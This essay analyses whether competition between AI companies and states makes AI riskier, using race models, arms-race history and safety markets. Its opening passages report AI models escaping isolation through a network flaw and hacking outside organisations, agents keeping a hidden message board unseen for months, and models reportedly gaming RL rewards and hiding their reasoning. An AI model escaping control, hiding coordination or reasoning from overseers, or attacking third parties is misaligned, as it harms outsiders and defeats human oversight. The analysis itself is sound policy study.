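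OpenAI said it should not have relied on isolation alone to contain highly capable models. It also admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. METR reviewed the agents' messages with OpenAI's permission, focusing on how the agents behaved and worked together. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi emphasizes that the agents had shared a message board for months before anyone detected it, and treats the breach as a reason for alarm about supervision and safety culture. Haste is not named as the cause in any of these explanations.

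Competition could still have contributed. Monitoring uses computing power that a company could use to improve its models, so a company competing with others has a reason to do without it. OpenAI had greatly expanded its monitoring by 18 August, four weeks after it admitted responsibility, so it could probably have monitored more before the breach. But it may not have thought monitoring necessary for computers that it believed were cut off from the internet. Showing that competition was to blame would require evidence such as an internal request for monitoring that managers refused because of the schedule.

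Accidents at other companies do not settle whether competition led to cuts in safety work. Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular accidentally left a test system connected to the internet, and Anthropic's models broke into three organizations. Meta reported a similar mistake in a test run by Irregular. Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, and Google disclosed this in September after The Wall Street Journal inquired. Similar accidents would be likely if all four companies were hurrying, but also if all four had underestimated what their models could do, and two of the accidents involved the same testing firm.

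### How else to explain the record

Competition has clearly affected what Anthropic promises. Its effect on OpenAI's testing times is plausible and well reported, but the newspapers relied on unnamed sources. The claim that it caused the Hugging Face breach is only an inference. Each of these could also have other causes, and several causes may have acted together.

Some of the accidents resulted from simple errors. The model that escaped OpenAI's controls on 20 September exploited a mistake in the network configuration. Hurried engineers make more mistakes, but a company that took twice as long could still have made this one.

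Some safety problems may also be too hard to solve quickly. In reinforcement learning, a more capable model can get better at earning rewards by getting round safety restrictions. Some advanced models reportedly hide their reasoning, which makes this behaviour difficult to detect. A longer test might reveal the problem without giving researchers a way to fix it. The company would then have to decide whether to continue, and competition would influence that decision more than the testing.

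Optimism fits OpenAI's record particularly well. In April 2025 the company expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the "Critical" level of danger. On 7 August 2026 it determined that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, and on 18 August it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Altman later said, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, that older safety frameworks had focused on releasing finished models rather than developing them. That focus would leave a gap in the rules for tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach, even at a company that was in no hurry.

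Ambition can also make a company hurry. In June 2026 OpenAI's leaders said they wanted to build an "automated AI researcher" that could speed up work on new models. A company that expected such a system to cure diseases or make it rich would want it soon, even if nobody else were building one. But OpenAI also complains that it has to make safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", which a company driven only by ambition would not need to know.

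## Why do states race?

OpenAI's complaint that it can't tell what standards other companies keep applies even more to governments, which hide their most dangerous work. Governments also have nobody to enforce their agreements, whereas a company can sue over a broken contract. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme, partly in closed cities that, as Emery-Xu and colleagues note, most maps left out. A company that falls behind loses profit, and its shareholders can put their money elsewhere, but a state that falls behind in weapons may lose territory or its independence.

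### Defences that look like preparations for attack

States that want only to be left alone can still end up in an arms race. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic account of how this happens. The dilemma is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. When Germany built a large fleet, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, objected that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. His objection had merit, but the British often overlooked how threatening their own navy looked to Germany.

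Jervis began with the stag hunt, or assurance game, in which restraint depends on trust. Trust is harder for states than for hunters because a government can't bind its successors, so even a state that trusts its rival's current leaders has to consider the next ones.

How bad the dilemma gets depends partly on whether it is easier to attack or to defend. Suppose defenders have the advantage, and a state can offset each extra £1 its rival spends on arms by spending 50p. If one side spends an extra £100 million, the other adds £50 million, the first replies with £25 million, and the race dies out after they have spent about £200 million between them. If attackers have the advantage and offsetting £1 costs £1.20, the replies to the same £100 million are £120 million, £144 million and £173 million, and they keep growing until one side runs out of money or goes to war.

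It also matters whether others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A state that builds fortresses along its border does not alarm its neighbours as much as one that buys tanks. Jervis combined the two conditions:

| | Attacking is easier | Defending is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons for attack and defence look alike** | Peaceful states arm like aggressors, and everyone has a reason to strike first | A milder dilemma, which peaceful states can often manage |
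| **They look different** | Peaceful states can arm without alarming others, but aggression may pay | The safest case |

Jervis thought most of history fitted the top right of this table. Europe before 1914 was closer to the top left, largely because its leaders were wrong about the technology. They expected a short war that would favour whoever moved first, so each side rushed to mobilize. But trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. If the leaders had known this, each side could have made itself safer by digging in, without giving the other any reason to attack.

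AI seems to belong in the top row. A model that finds flaws in software can help a government repair its own systems or break into someone else's, and a data centre looks the same from the outside in either case. It is less clear which column AI belongs in, because scholars cited in *Safety Not Guaranteed* disagree about whether hacking favours the attacker or the defender.

### Racing against rivals who were far behind

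Fear of a German atomic bomb was a major reason the United States started its own bomb program. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the next year Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. Einstein later said he would have "done nothing for the bomb" if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

The fear also influenced how much risk the Americans would accept. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. His colleagues worked out that this was very unlikely, but some remained uneasy until they tested the first bomb in July 1945. *Safety Not Guaranteed* attributes the decision to go ahead partly to the fear of a German bomb. That fear can explain why the work began and why it was so hurried, but not the test itself, because Germany had surrendered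 two months earlier.

The Americans had known since November 1944, when a scientific intelligence team following the Allied armies found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards because its original purpose had gone, but almost everyone else stayed. By then the United States had other reasons to continue. It was still fighting Japan, some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union, and the government had spent more than a billion dollars on a weapon that was nearly finished.

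The "missile gap" of about 1960 was a similar mistake, but the rival encouraged it. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He meant intercontinental ballistic missiles, which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds as early as 1959. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had 4, while the United States had 40.

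Soviet leaders had apparently hoped that the United States would give up the race if it seemed hopelessly behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the bluff backfired because the Soviet Union never proved its claims. American officials couldn't tell how far ahead their rival was, so they built as fast as they could. They kept building after they learned in 1961 that the United States was ahead. By the same account, the country had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, at least 96 per cent of them built after that discovery. Many were probably already on order, and the Soviet Union was building more too. But if fear of being behind had been the only reason for the programme, the United States should have cut it short in 1961.

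Secrecy can also prevent a race. South Africa built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without announcing them, and no rival hurried to match it. By contrast, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, openly in October 1957. President Eisenhower had not given speed much priority in the American satellite programme until then, but the United States had a satellite in orbit four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues use these cases to illustrate their theory rather than to test it, and some secret programmes have provoked races, including the one to build the atomic bomb.

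### When does it help to know how the rival is doing?

These cases suggest that better information should make races safer, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model it could do the opposite when teams learned that they were nearly level. Emery-Xu and colleagues also subtract safety from capability to get a state's performance, but luck plays a part in their model. If a state's performance exceeds its rival's by *g*, its chance of winning is

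1 / (1 + e^(−*mg*))

where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. In one of their examples, capability ranges from 0 to 1.44, complete safety costs 1, and each state considers a rival's victory nearly as bad as a disaster. Making everyone's capability public then makes the race safer if *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous if it is above. At 6, a state that is ahead by 0.1 has a 65 per cent chance of winning.

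A lead probably becomes more decisive as a technology nears completion. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody knew how much an extra laboratory would help. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the Americans to forecast when they would finish, and they greatly increased their spending. If AI follows the same pattern, information that is harmless now could become dangerous near the end. But the model has only two states, each choosing its level of safety once, and Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that *m* is hard to measure.

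### When does a laggard gamble?

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that a state that is behind but still has a chance may be the one to worry about. In their model, two states learn more about a technology over time. At any point, each can wait, use a weaker version it understands well, or use the most powerful version it can build. A disaster hurts both states.

A simplified example shows how a laggard might decide. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a chance *w* of winning and a chance *d* of causing a disaster, and otherwise it loses anyway. Losing is *e* times as bad as a disaster, where *e* is less than 1. Deploying is then the better choice if

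*e* > *d* / (*w* + *d*)

If gambling carries an 11 per cent chance of disaster and a 39 per cent chance of winning, the laggard gambles when losing is more than 22 per cent as bad as a disaster. If its chance of winning is 2 per cent, losing must be more than 85 per cent as bad. A laggard is therefore most dangerous when it is hostile and fairly capable. If it caught up, it would understand the technology better and might field an equally powerful system with a 1 per cent risk instead of 11, so closing the gap could make the race safer. In the meantime, the leader may also take more risks to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

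Safety research can backfire in the same model. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, where hostility is fairly low, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If the chance is above about 20 per cent, they can both hold back until they know more. Reducing the chance from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore increase the overall danger by making the technology just safe enough to use. Further reductions would then help. When hostility is higher, states are more willing to use a dangerous technology anyway, so making it safer is more likely to reduce the overall danger.

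Stafford and colleagues assume that each state can see exactly how much its rival knows, which was untrue of the atomic bomb and the missile gap. They also assume that both states would rather lose the race than have a disaster, that extra research costs nothing, and that a state which learns enough can use the technology without risk. They found broadly similar results when they dropped the last assumption. They focus on the safest outcome the states could reach, so real rivals who mistrust each other might do worse.

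### Racing although everyone expects to lose

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is the bleakest of these models. It describes a "suicide region" in which states deploy AGI even though they expect to be worse off for it. Suppose AGI is worth *V* to the first state that deploys it and nothing to the other, and deploying it costs 10. There is an 80 per cent chance that it is safe. If it isn't, each state loses 500.

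If *V* is 100, the first state to deploy can expect

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 − 10 = −30

and the other can expect −100. Both would be better off without AGI, but a state that is sure its rival will deploy prefers −30 to −100. A state in that position deploys if *V* is above 12.5, although AGI is worth having only if *V* is above 137.5. The suicide region lies between these two values. Doubling the loss from a disaster to 1,000 raises the upper limit to 262.5 and leaves the lower one unchanged, so a worse disaster makes the region larger.

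Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power that doesn't attack can expect to survive, so it has more reason to wait the worse a war would be. But a state that doesn't deploy AGI still suffers if its rival's AGI goes wrong.

The race gets worse when each state trusts itself more than its rival. Suppose each thinks its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. Each then believes that deploying first would reduce everyone's risk of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth 50 to it. It would therefore give up 10 to deploy AGI even if AGI were otherwise worthless. This means the states that most fear a disaster can have the strongest reason to hurry.

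The result depends heavily on each state expecting the other to deploy. If neither does, both get 0. Suppose that when both try to deploy, each has an equal chance of being first:

| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −100, −30 |
| **A deploys** | −30, −100 | −65, −65 |

This is an assurance game. A state does better to wait if it thinks its rival is more than 54 per cent likely to wait. If the loss from a disaster is 1,000 instead of 500, that threshold falls to 21 per cent, so a worse disaster makes restraint easier. Tan discusses a similar conclusion from a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which stable cooperation is possible if the loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model describes the time before a race starts, whereas his begins with the rival already accelerating. The two models differ mainly in whether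 each side can still persuade the other that it will wait. Tan also assumes that the states are identical, that they are indifferent to risk as such, and that the winner takes nearly everything.

### The United States and China

American policy treats AI as a race that the country has to win. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled "Winning the Race" and makes global dominance its main goal. In 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to use AI in more of their systems. He argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn’t Real*). Alignment here means AI doing what people want. According to NDTV, President Trump told the heads of AI companies that they must not slow down because "whoever wins AI, wins".

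In 2017 China's government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. China has also invested heavily in making its own advanced chips. In 2022 the United States tightened its restrictions on selling such chips to China, to keep the Chinese military from using them to develop weapons. It also began to subsidize chip factories at home, on condition that the companies did not build new factories in China for the most advanced chips.

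Each of these policies can be defensive. A country that depends on a rival for chips is vulnerable, and so is one whose rival has better weapons. But an American official who sees China building chip factories can't tell whether the chips are meant for phones or missiles, and a Chinese official may see export controls as an attempt to hold the whole economy back. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race will probably intensify as AGI gets closer.

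In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Talking requires little of either government, so the agreement is weak evidence that either intends to slow down, and Trump's warning to the companies is evidence to the contrary. The dialogue could still be useful if it lets each side correct mistakes like the missile gap.

### Is there anything to win?

The argument for racing is that a lead in AI could be decisive. The Action Plan says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Vice President J. D. Vance has warned that if the United States paused, Americans could end up "enslaved" to AI controlled by China. Even if the race has no definite end, a one-year lead could matter a great deal if the leading state's AI could disable a rival's weapons, or if AI systems improved their successors so quickly that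 the rival never caught up.

Law professors Arbel and Tokson think this is a mistake. The space race ended when somebody landed on the Moon, but a military AI race has no such endpoint. New weapons have usually spread to every country able to build them, so a leader could make its victory permanent only by conquering or crippling its rival. That would be a war, and they think politicians who want one should say so. They also doubt that even very advanced AI could protect a country from nuclear retaliation, because many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks that AI could attack.

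Their other main argument is that knowledge spreads to competitors. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned at length before it answered. OpenAI revealed little about how o1 worked, but competitors could see from the release that the approach was worth pursuing. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models, to train their own. If knowledge spreads this easily, a leader that speeds up also helps its rivals move faster.

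Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a few countries have kept their lead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make the most advanced chips, because these depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. They expect AI to be different, since its advances spread through papers, products and staff who change jobs. But AI also needs chips, so the export controls may protect an American lead better than secrecy about algorithms would.

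How much an American pause would shrink the lead over China depends on how much of China's progress relies on American work. Suppose China is seven months behind, the average that Epoch AI estimates, and American companies pause for six months. If Chinese companies would progress just as fast without American work to follow, the lead shrinks to one month. If half of their progress comes from following the Americans and would stop during a pause, the lead shrinks to four months. If all of it does, the lead stays at seven months. The leaks that Arbel and Tokson describe suggest that the true share is somewhere between none and all, but nobody has measured it.

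The claim that AI will soon improve itself is harder to answer. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, and they point out that shortages of hardware and electricity would slow a leader down. In 2024, they say, China added more generating capacity than the entire American grid has. These are good reasons to doubt that a leader would pull far ahead, but they don't rule it out. American officials had a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb. According to Jervis, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought catastrophe would be almost certain. Both countries soon had the weapon, and neither was able to use a lead to defeat the other. That counts somewhat against the supporters, but the comparison with AI is limited because a hydrogen bomb can't design a better version of itself.

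Arbel and Tokson also argue that calling AI a race helps to create one, because each country's investment looks like a threat to the other. This is the security dilemma again, and it can arise without the word "race", since each country would still see the other's data centres. But when politicians talk of dominance, they remove any doubt about what the data centres are for.

### How fear of China protects companies from rules

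The fear of losing to China also affects how governments treat AI companies at home. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. He argues that reducing the superpowers' rivalry would also make the companies less ruthless.

In May 2026, Trump postponed an order creating a voluntary system for federal agencies to review advanced models before release. He told reporters that he didn't want anything to get in the way of the American lead over China. In June he signed a weaker version, which asked some companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before releasing them.

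Companies and their allies make the same argument. Leading the Future, a political fund supported by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, says that AI rules would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Ferguson reports that the fund raised more than $125 million in a year. When Congress considered stopping American states from regulating AI for ten years, a technology lobbyist argued that different rules in each state would slow the country down in its race with China. Some of these people may sincerely fear China, but because rules cost the companies money, they would have a reason to make this argument even if they didn't.

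The argument has some force if a rule would slow American companies a great deal and Chinese companies not at all. It is weaker if the delay is small. Even if a 30-day review shortened a seven-month lead by the full 30 days, about six months would be left. The loss could be smaller, because a company can keep training its next model while officials examine the current one.

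## When does competition make a technology safer?

A company that tests for longer may release its product after its rivals do, but it may also win their customers. Volvo, for example, has marketed its cars on safety for decades. This strategy is profitable only if buyers can tell that the product is safer. The harm from a fault also has to fall on the buyer or the seller, because otherwise neither has much reason to pay to prevent it. For the seller to bear the cost, people have to be able to trace the fault to the firm responsible.

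### A firm that gains by testing

Suppose two firms sell similar software for £1,000 a copy and have 1,000 customers each. One copy in ten has a fault that costs its owner £5,000. Three more months of testing would cost a firm £100,000 and reduce faulty copies to one in fifty. The average customer's expected loss would fall from £500 to £100, so the tested product would be worth £400 more.

Suppose that customers can see the difference, and that when only one firm tests, 200 of its rival's customers switch to it. The firm then gains £200,000 in sales for £100,000 of testing. Its rival has the same reason to test, since testing would win those customers back. Once both have tested, each has 1,000 customers again and is £100,000 poorer, while the customers are £800,000 better off in total. The firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, but here it makes them more careful.

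If customers can't tell which product is safer, nobody switches. Testing then costs £100,000 and brings in nothing, so neither firm does it. A firm may still test if it has to compensate the victims:

| Who bears the harm | Can customers judge safety? | Firm's gain from testing, before the £100,000 cost |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Yes | £200,000 |
| Customers | No | Nothing |
| The firm, for every fault | No | £400,000 |
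| The firm, for the one fault in five that victims can trace | No | £80,000 |
| Outsiders, without compensation | Yes | Nothing |

Contrary to the assumption in the last row, some customers do care about outsiders, but few will pay as much to protect strangers as to protect themselves.

### Cars and airlines

Published crash-test results let car buyers see how safe a model is. Euro NCAP, a European organization that crash-tests new cars, published its first results in February 1997. Carmakers complained that no car could earn four stars for protecting its occupants, but a Volvo did five months later. The Rover 100 had earned only one star. Its sales collapsed, and Rover stopped making it within a year.

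Crash-test ratings seem to measure real protection. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found that drivers of cars rated "good" in its original frontal test were 46 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". Part of the gap may come from differences between the people who buy "good" cars and those who buy "poor" ones.

Carmakers also concentrate on what the tests cover. In 2012 the institute began testing crashes in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier, and just 2 of the first 11 cars earned a "good" rating. Carmakers then strengthened their designs. In 2016 the institute tried the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had done well on the driver's side, and only one did equally well.

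Airlines hardly ever compete on safety. In *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, Savage says economic theory suggests that they should, because an airline offering unusual safety at a high fare would avoid a price war with one offering less safety at a low fare. But passengers can't easily tell ordinary airlines apart, because accidents are so rare. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) followed 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986, and each had a fatal accident about once every six years on average. At that rate, an airline twice as dangerous as the average would still have a 19 per cent chance of going five years without one.

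In theory, if passengers could not tell airlines apart, every airline would cut safety to the level that minimized its own costs. Savage thinks this hasn't happened partly because passengers do recognize a notoriously dangerous airline. But airlines lose only a modest amount of demand after a crash. American airlines that had one between 1960 and 1985 lost the equivalent of 10 to 15 per cent of a month's demand. In Taiwan, the loss was about 22 per cent a month for two and a half months, roughly four times as much in total. Demand for other Taiwanese airlines also fell by about 5 per cent, so an airline has some reason to care about its rivals' safety. Because regulators also set minimum standards, airlines' good safety record is weak evidence of what competition alone would achieve.

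### Software patches and nuclear plants

Customers can easily see how quickly a software company fixes a known security flaw. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) measured the effect of competition by comparing flaws shared by different numbers of companies. Companies patched a flaw faster when it also affected direct competitors or companies in other markets.

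An earlier version of the study, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (2005), estimated that comparison with direct competitors brought a patch forward by 52 days on average. The threat that another affected company would patch first brought it forward by about 24 days. Once one company releases a patch, attackers can study it to find the same flaw in other affected companies' products. Companies with 10 per cent higher sales also patched about two and a half days sooner, perhaps because they had more customers to lose.

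Publicity may have a similar effect. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2005), in *An Empirical Analysis of Vendor Response to Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, estimated that making a flaw public speeds up the patch by almost 29 days. The blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted the researchers' data and questioned this effect. A plot can't settle the question, because the flaws people publish may be less urgent than those they report privately.

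An earlier version of Jo (2024), *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, covering 2009 to 2018, found that web browser makers released security patches faster when the market was more concentrated and competition was weaker. Browsers are free to users and earn money from advertising, so a browser with a large share of users has more revenue to protect, which might outweigh the weaker threat from rivals. Even where competition does speed up patches, it may also lead companies to sell software with more bugs to begin with.

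A seller of nuclear power may have a strong reason to be careful even if its customers never think about safety. From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that competed in wholesale electricity markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors before and after the sales with reactors that stayed under price regulation, to account for nationwide trends. The sold reactors became safer, with fewer fires, fewer unplanned changes in power, fewer serious enforcement actions and less radiation exposure for workers. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, but safety improved even though the reactors were producing more electricity, which could have been expected to cause more accidents.

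Hausman suggests that the new owners took more care because a shutdown cost them more. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $20 above its running costs on each megawatt-hour, a day's shutdown costs its owner $480,000. A utility whose regulated prices cover its costs may bear less of that loss. The incentive depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and it could weaken when a plant is about to close for good. Hausman could not measure the risk of a catastrophe directly. The law limits what an owner must pay for one, so owners may have much stronger reasons to avoid small accidents than very large ones.

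### Safety when profits fall

Competition also reduces profits, which may leave less money for safety. In Rose's data, when an airline's operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the following year was about 7 per cent lower. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The relationship was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, so it does not simply reflect well-managed airlines being both more profitable and safer.

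The link between profit and accidents seemed to be concentrated among smaller airlines, and the largest showed no clear link. Rose suggests that regulators may have watched the largest airlines more closely, or that these airlines may have found it easier to raise money. Her data also show no rise in accident risk after the United States deregulated fares and routes in 1978, so more competition did not visibly make flying more dangerous.

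Later evidence on how profits affect safety is mixed. One study that Savage describes found much the same pattern as Rose in American data from 1980 to 2002, but another found that smaller Canadian airlines with higher margins had more accidents. Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University (BYU), studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. BYU reports that an accident was 7 per cent less likely for every 10 per cent that an airline's profits deviated from its target, in either direction. An airline just short of its target may be most tempted to spend less on safety.

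### Who pays when an AI model makes a mistake?

Some AI faults meet all three conditions. A business can test whether a chatbot gives wrong answers, and it may lose customers or money if the chatbot does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after the airline's chatbot misinformed him about discounted fares. The order gave the airline a reason to want a more reliable chatbot.

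Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models this kind of fault in a paper from October. One company provides a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies, which use it in their own products. The provider first decides how much safety training to do and then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms can add safety training of their own before they compete for customers. A firm's cost per sale is

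*a* + *b*/*n*^*β*

where *n* is the amount of safety data behind its version of the model, *a* is the cost with perfect training, *b* measures how costly faults are, and *β* measures how quickly more data reduces them.

Putting illustrative values into Tsoy's formulas, with fairly similar products and *β* = 1, gives these amounts of safety data per firm. The amount that two competing firms choose is set at 100:

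| | Two firms | Five firms |
|---|---|---|
| What the firms choose | 100 | 80 |
| What would maximize the industry's profit | 77 | 42 |
| What would maximize profits and customers' gains from the product | 107 | 73 |

Competing firms invest more in safety than would be most profitable for the industry. A firm with fewer faults has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, which benefits the firm but not the industry as a whole. But more competition can mean less safety, even in a market that rewards safety. When there are five firms instead of two, each invests less because it has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of training.

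The provider has a weaker incentive because, in the main model, it pays nothing when a fault occurs and benefits from safety only through the fees that firms will pay for a better model. If it captures half of the benefit from safety, it may collect only a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. Each firm may then make up the difference by repeating training that the provider could have done once.

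Tsoy's main model has only one provider, so it can't show how rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic affects safety. It also assumes that extra safety training never makes an AI model less useful, and it leaves out catastrophic risks. The table's last row counts harm to customers only to the extent that it costs the firms. The results are therefore most relevant to frequent, fairly small faults, which firms have a financial reason to fix.

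### The race to the top

Anthropic argues that a company can make its rivals safer by setting an example. It lists starting a "race to the top on safety" among the values on its website, and hopes that developers will have to compete to build the safest systems. *Core Views on AI Safety*, its 2023 statement, explains that the company builds powerful models because some dangers may appear only in the most capable ones. Researchers need access to such models to study those dangers, and the models are very expensive to build. A company at the frontier can also show that a precaution is practical, which makes it harder for rivals to refuse when customers, staff or governments ask for the same.

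Published safety frameworks are the best example of a practice that spread. Anthropic released its first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. The order of events fits Anthropic's argument, but governments were also pressing for such policies. The British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

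Another of Amodei's examples is research into what happens inside a neural network, which he said other companies took up after Anthropic invested in it without any immediate commercial benefit. But Chris Olah, who leads much of Anthropic's research in this area, had done similar work at Google and OpenAI before he helped to found the company, so Anthropic probably enlarged the field rather than starting it. Good practices can also spread from other companies. OpenAI published a long report on GPT-4's dangers in March 2023, and such reports have since become common among its rivals.

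Critics object that a safety-minded company is still another competitor. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if no team knows anyone's capability and each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, adding a fourth team can raise the risk of disaster from 33 to 50 per cent. To cancel that increase, the newcomer would have to persuade every team to take a third more precautions. Setting a good example might achieve that, but a company can publish a safety framework much more easily than it can change how it works.

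Anthropic has also become more of a competitor. It says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Two years later, Claude took the lead from GPT-4, and rivals now copy both Anthropic's precautions and its products, such as Claude Code.

Whether Anthropic has done more good than harm depends on what would have happened without it. Several of its founders came from OpenAI. If they had stayed, they might have made OpenAI more careful, or they might have had little influence. Other companies would probably have released strong models anyway, but perhaps later. The spread of safety frameworks is reasonable evidence that a company can influence its rivals' published policies, but much weaker evidence that this influence makes their models safer, especially since both Anthropic and OpenAI have made some of their promises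 depend on what competitors do.

### Harm to people who are not customers

Car buyers have more reason to pay for their own safety than for other people's. Euro NCAP rated how well cars protected pedestrians from the beginning, but carmakers were slower to improve those scores than occupant scores. In 2009 it made pedestrian protection part of a car's overall rating, so a carmaker could no longer ignore it and still get top marks. Buyers may even pay for features that endanger others. A heavier car protects its occupants better, but Anderson and Auffhammer (2014), in *Pounds That Kill*, estimated that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier increases the risk of death by 47 per cent.

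AI can harm outsiders, as in the Hugging Face breach, even if the developer's customers lose nothing. The harm can also be hard to trace, and a company loses few customers over an accident that nobody connects with it. The public did not learn for months that Google's model had hacked three companies.

The incentive is weaker still if an accident could hurt everyone. Suppose a precaution would prevent £800 million of expected harm, spread evenly over 8 billion people, and the company that could take it has 10 million customers. Each customer would gain 10p, so together they should be willing to pay about £1 million for the precaution, one eight-hundredth of the harm it prevents. But a customer gets that 10p whether or not he buys from the careful company, as long as enough other people do, so he has almost no reason to pay extra. He also remains exposed to any danger from the careless company's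 model.

Making companies pay for the harm would help, but only up to what each company is worth. A company worth $1.5 trillion, as investors valued Anthropic in November 2026, could pay for at most a tenth of a disaster that cost $15 trillion. Once the damage exceeds the company's value, its shareholders have nothing more to lose if the disaster gets worse. Customers also cannot learn from experience which company is most likely to cause such a disaster, because every company will have a clean record until the first disaster happens.

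## When will rivals slow down without being made to?

Customers give an AI company little reason to prevent a disaster that would hurt everyone, but the company has its own reason to prevent one, because it would lose all its future profits. When asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. If both men meant what they said, their companies might not need an enforceable agreement, as long as each was confident that the others were slowing down too.

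### Keeping pace with safety

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study when two firms can slow down without anyone forcing them to. Each firm chooses how fast to develop at every moment, from zero to full speed. Safety research sets a threshold, which rises at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is beyond the threshold, and it would end both firms' profits for good. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate *β*.

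Suppose the firms are level and exactly at the threshold, with *g* = 0.5, *α* = 0.3 and *β* = 0.1. If both race, their profits grow by 20 per cent a year (*α* − *β*). If both pace themselves to stay at the threshold, they develop at half speed and their profits grow by 10 per cent. Let future profits lose value at a discount rate *r* of 25 per cent a year, and let *λ* be the hazard rate of a disaster above the threshold. Measured in years of current profit, the two paths are worth:

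Pacing: 1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) = 1 / 0.15 = 6.67

Racing: 1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*) = 1 / (0.05 + *λ*)

At a hazard of 10 per cent a year, racing is also worth 6.67. This cutoff hazard equals (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing. If the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, the same formula applies to an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the rising one.

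Above the cutoff, both firms prefer pacing together to racing together. That doesn't mean they will pace, because each still has to decide what to do given what it expects of the other. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up 15 per cent of growth a year, or (1 − *g*)*α*, because it loses its own progress without getting any restraint in return. The outcome therefore depends on two cutoffs:

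| Hazard per year | Both pace | Both race | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.67 | 10.00 | Only racing |
| 12% | 6.67 | 5.88 | Racing or pacing |
| 20% | 6.67 | 4.00 | Only pacing |

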